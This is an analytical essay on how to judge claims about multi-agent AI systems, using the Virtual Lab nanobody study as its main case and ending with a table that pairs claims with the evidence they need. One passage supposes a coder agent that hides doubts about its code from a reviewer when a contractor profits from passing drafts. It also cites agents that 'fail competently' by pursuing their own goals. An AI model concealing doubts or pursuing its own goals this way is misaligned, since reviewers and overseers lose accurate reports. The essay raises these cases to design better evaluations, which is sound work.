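People contributed more than the usual figure of about 1 percent suggests. *Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Modeling Amid the Rise of Agentic AI* puts the human share at 1.3 percent of the input by word count. Stanford's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) reports an estimate by James Zou, one of the study's senior authors, that his team intervenes about 1 percent of the time. Neither figure measures influence. The human researchers wrote the role prompts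 for the Principal Investigator and the critic, set the agenda and number of rounds for each meeting, and built tools into the system when the agents asked for them. Hu, Ren and colleagues report that the researchers also guided the writing of the scripts, stored the finished versions by hand and ran the final workflow.

The choice of nanobodies shows how a few words written by humans can influence what agents decide. The project description named both nanobodies and ordinary antibodies, and the agenda asked which of the two the team would design. Zou told Stanford that the agents preferred nanobodies from the beginning of their meetings. Freethink reports that they resisted choosing and suggested trying both, until the researchers revised the prompt to insist on one. The agents may well have had good reasons for their choice once they had to make it, but an evaluator who wanted to divide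 the credit between them and the researchers would need every version of the prompts, including discarded ones.

### What the two nanobodies establish

The workflow started from four known nanobodies and produced 23 altered versions of each. It combined three existing programs. ESM, a language model trained on proteins, estimated which mutations were plausible. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how the mutated nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein, and Rosetta estimated how strongly the two would bind. The workflow then used a weighted score to select the candidates.

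Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe the laboratory results in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the study. Bacteria produced more than 90 percent of the designs as soluble proteins, so the mutations had mostly not ruined the molecule. A version of the nanobody Nb21 with four changes gained binding to the variants JN.1 and KP.3 and still bound the original Wuhan strain strongly. A version of Ty1, also with four changes, bound JN.1, which the unaltered Ty1 did not.

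The binding results are solid evidence about the molecules, because binding in a test doesn't depend on who or what proposed the design. They also show that people, GPT-4o and three protein programs can together produce useful candidates within days. The candidates aren't medicines yet, and Kim, Kwon and colleagues note that researchers still have to test whether the molecules neutralize the virus, how long they last in the body and whether they are safe.

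There is less evidence on whether the work needed a team. Zou told Freethink that agents with different specialties did better than one AI or several general "scientist" AIs. *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*, from CZ Biohub, where the laboratory tests took place, repeats the claim about a single agent but gives no figures. Kim, Kwon and colleagues add that groups of generic agents argued redundantly and often failed to settle on a strategy. If so, specialized instructions helped, but a single agent could follow the same instructions.

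The team also made many attempts. According to the tutorial, a meeting with three scientists and three rounds takes about 17 replies, including the opening and the final summary. The researchers could run the same meeting several times and have the Principal Investigator merge the results. Zou's lecture slides, *The Virtual Lab of AI Scientists*, show five parallel meetings merged into one answer. Five meetings of that size and the merge would take about 86 replies. Comparing the team with one AI that answers once would therefore test the effect of the extra computation as well as the roles.

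The agents' discussion seems to have needed help. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* quotes Swanson as saying the agents were "too agreeable with each other". Zou considers the critic especially helpful, and CZ Biohub quotes him as saying it reduced hallucinations. Deleting the critic's messages, or replacing them with criticism from another meeting, would show whether their content improved the design or another round of revision was enough.

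A fair control would give one agent the same agenda, the same tools, the critic's checklist and the same number of replies, including five separate runs and a merge. The laboratory would then test both sets of designs without knowing which method had produced them. Even then, 92 designs from each method might be too few to show a difference. If the single agent produced no improved binder, that would be weak evidence against it, because the only two successes among 184 equally promising designs would fall in the same set about half the time. Comparing the two methods would take many more tested designs or a method with a much higher success rate.

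*Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (2026) uses computer simulations, which are cheaper, to compare a multi-agent system with Bayesian optimization, an established statistical method that uses the scores of earlier candidates to choose the next ones. The two performed comparably. The study also found that agents produced better candidates when shown earlier scored variants and worse ones when given tools. A comparison of one agent with several would therefore have to hold both constant. The study included no laboratory tests and its only goal was strong binding, so it can't show that Bayesian optimization would have found the Virtual Lab's two nanobodies. But it does suggest that a study of this kind should include a method without a language model.

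### From role-play to deployment and back

Much research on how agents deal with each other uses copies of one model that a single researcher controls, and the results may not hold when different companies run the agents. Suppose Microsoft's reviewer worked for a customer and the coder worked for a contractor who earned more when the first draft passed. The coder would then have a reason to hide doubts about its code, and neither side could rewrite the other's prompt. A role-played version might still have one program controlling every context, or one writer controlling both characters. In the bargaining simulations described earlier, a single writer produced far more sales than agents with separate contexts, and agents from two companies might agree even less often.

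*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes two ways a multi-agent system can fail differently from its members. Interaction can make known failures more or less common, and it can create failures that no agent has alone. The report also distinguishes agents that "fail incompetently", for instance because they are unreliable, from agents that "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals in ways that harm the whole system. A role-played coder and reviewer with one shared goal can reveal many incompetent failures, but they are a poor test for competent ones unless the researcher gives them conflicting goals and keeps each one's goal out of the other's context.

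A simulated failure is usually a reliable warning, and a simulated success is little evidence that the deployed system will succeed, but some failures disappear in deployment. If two copies of a model overlook the same bug, a reviewer running on another company's model may catch it. If a coder and a reviewer misunderstand each other's code because their prompts are vague, two companies with a written contract about the interface might avoid the problem. A simulated failure shows what can happen under the tested conditions, but only a test closer to the deployed system can show how often it happens in deployment.

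An evaluation is more informative if it changes one property at a time. The researcher could start with copies of one model playing different roles in a single conversation, then separate their contexts, use different models, let them act concurrently, and finally have two organizations run them, each with its own goals. Suppose one agent reviews another's work and catches 70 percent of faults at every step until the last, when it catches 40 percent. The earlier tests measured its skill well but didn't predict how it would behave under a conflict of interest.

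To reproduce a deployed team's failure in a small simulation, someone with the log can resend the exact context of the failed call to the same model and see how often the failure recurs. But if any message changes, the recorded messages after it are no longer valid. If the coder agent returns a different function, for example, the recorded review no longer applies, so every later call has to run again. The simulation also needs the same files, permissions and delays. Two agents that take turns in a test can't reproduce a file overwritten through simultaneous edits, even with the same prompts.

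The model may have changed as well. PyPI's *Virtual Lab*, the software's download page, lists GPT-5.2 as the default model. Someone who repeats the nanobody project with the default settings would therefore be testing a newer model than GPT-4o. Whether the new designs were better or worse, they wouldn't show that the original team had been effective or refute the original result.

Findings about how to organize a team of agents may also apply only to the task tested. La Malfa and colleagues cite a method that reduced token use by 28 to 73 percent by learning which agents should communicate, but the learned pattern did not carry over to other tasks. A company that tunes its agents' communication in a small simulation should expect to retest it on the real work.

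The table matches common claims with the evidence that would support them.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| "The system has several agents" | A stated definition of "agent", the call log and the exact contexts | Different names in a transcript |
| "The agents have private memory" | Memory stores over several calls and a list of who can read them | A character that says it has a secret |
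| "The reviewer gives a second opinion" | Both roles' contexts and models, and how often they make the same mistakes on tasks with known answers | A separate role prompt or an approval |
| "The agents work concurrently" | Times of calls and of each read or change to shared files | A short total running time |
| "Using different models improved the result" | All combinations of models and roles | A higher score after adding a stronger model |
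| "The discussion improved the answer" | Runs with deleted and mismatched messages, and copies that revise alone | Agreement at the end |
| "The specialist roles were necessary" | One agent with the same instructions, tools and budget | A win over one agent with a minimal prompt |
| "The group coordinated" | Synergy about a stated outcome, compared with shuffled records and agents that respond separately to the same feedback | A high team score |
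| "The system designed a nanobody that binds better" | Laboratory tests against the unaltered nanobody | A good score from a prediction program |
| "A team of agents was needed to design it" | A matched single agent, a method without language models and enough laboratory tests to tell them apart | Two successful designs |
| "The agents did it with almost no human help" | All prompts, agendas, discarded runs and manual steps | The human share of the words |
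| "The result applies to agents from different companies" | Tests with separate operators, goals, contexts and models | Role-play between copies |
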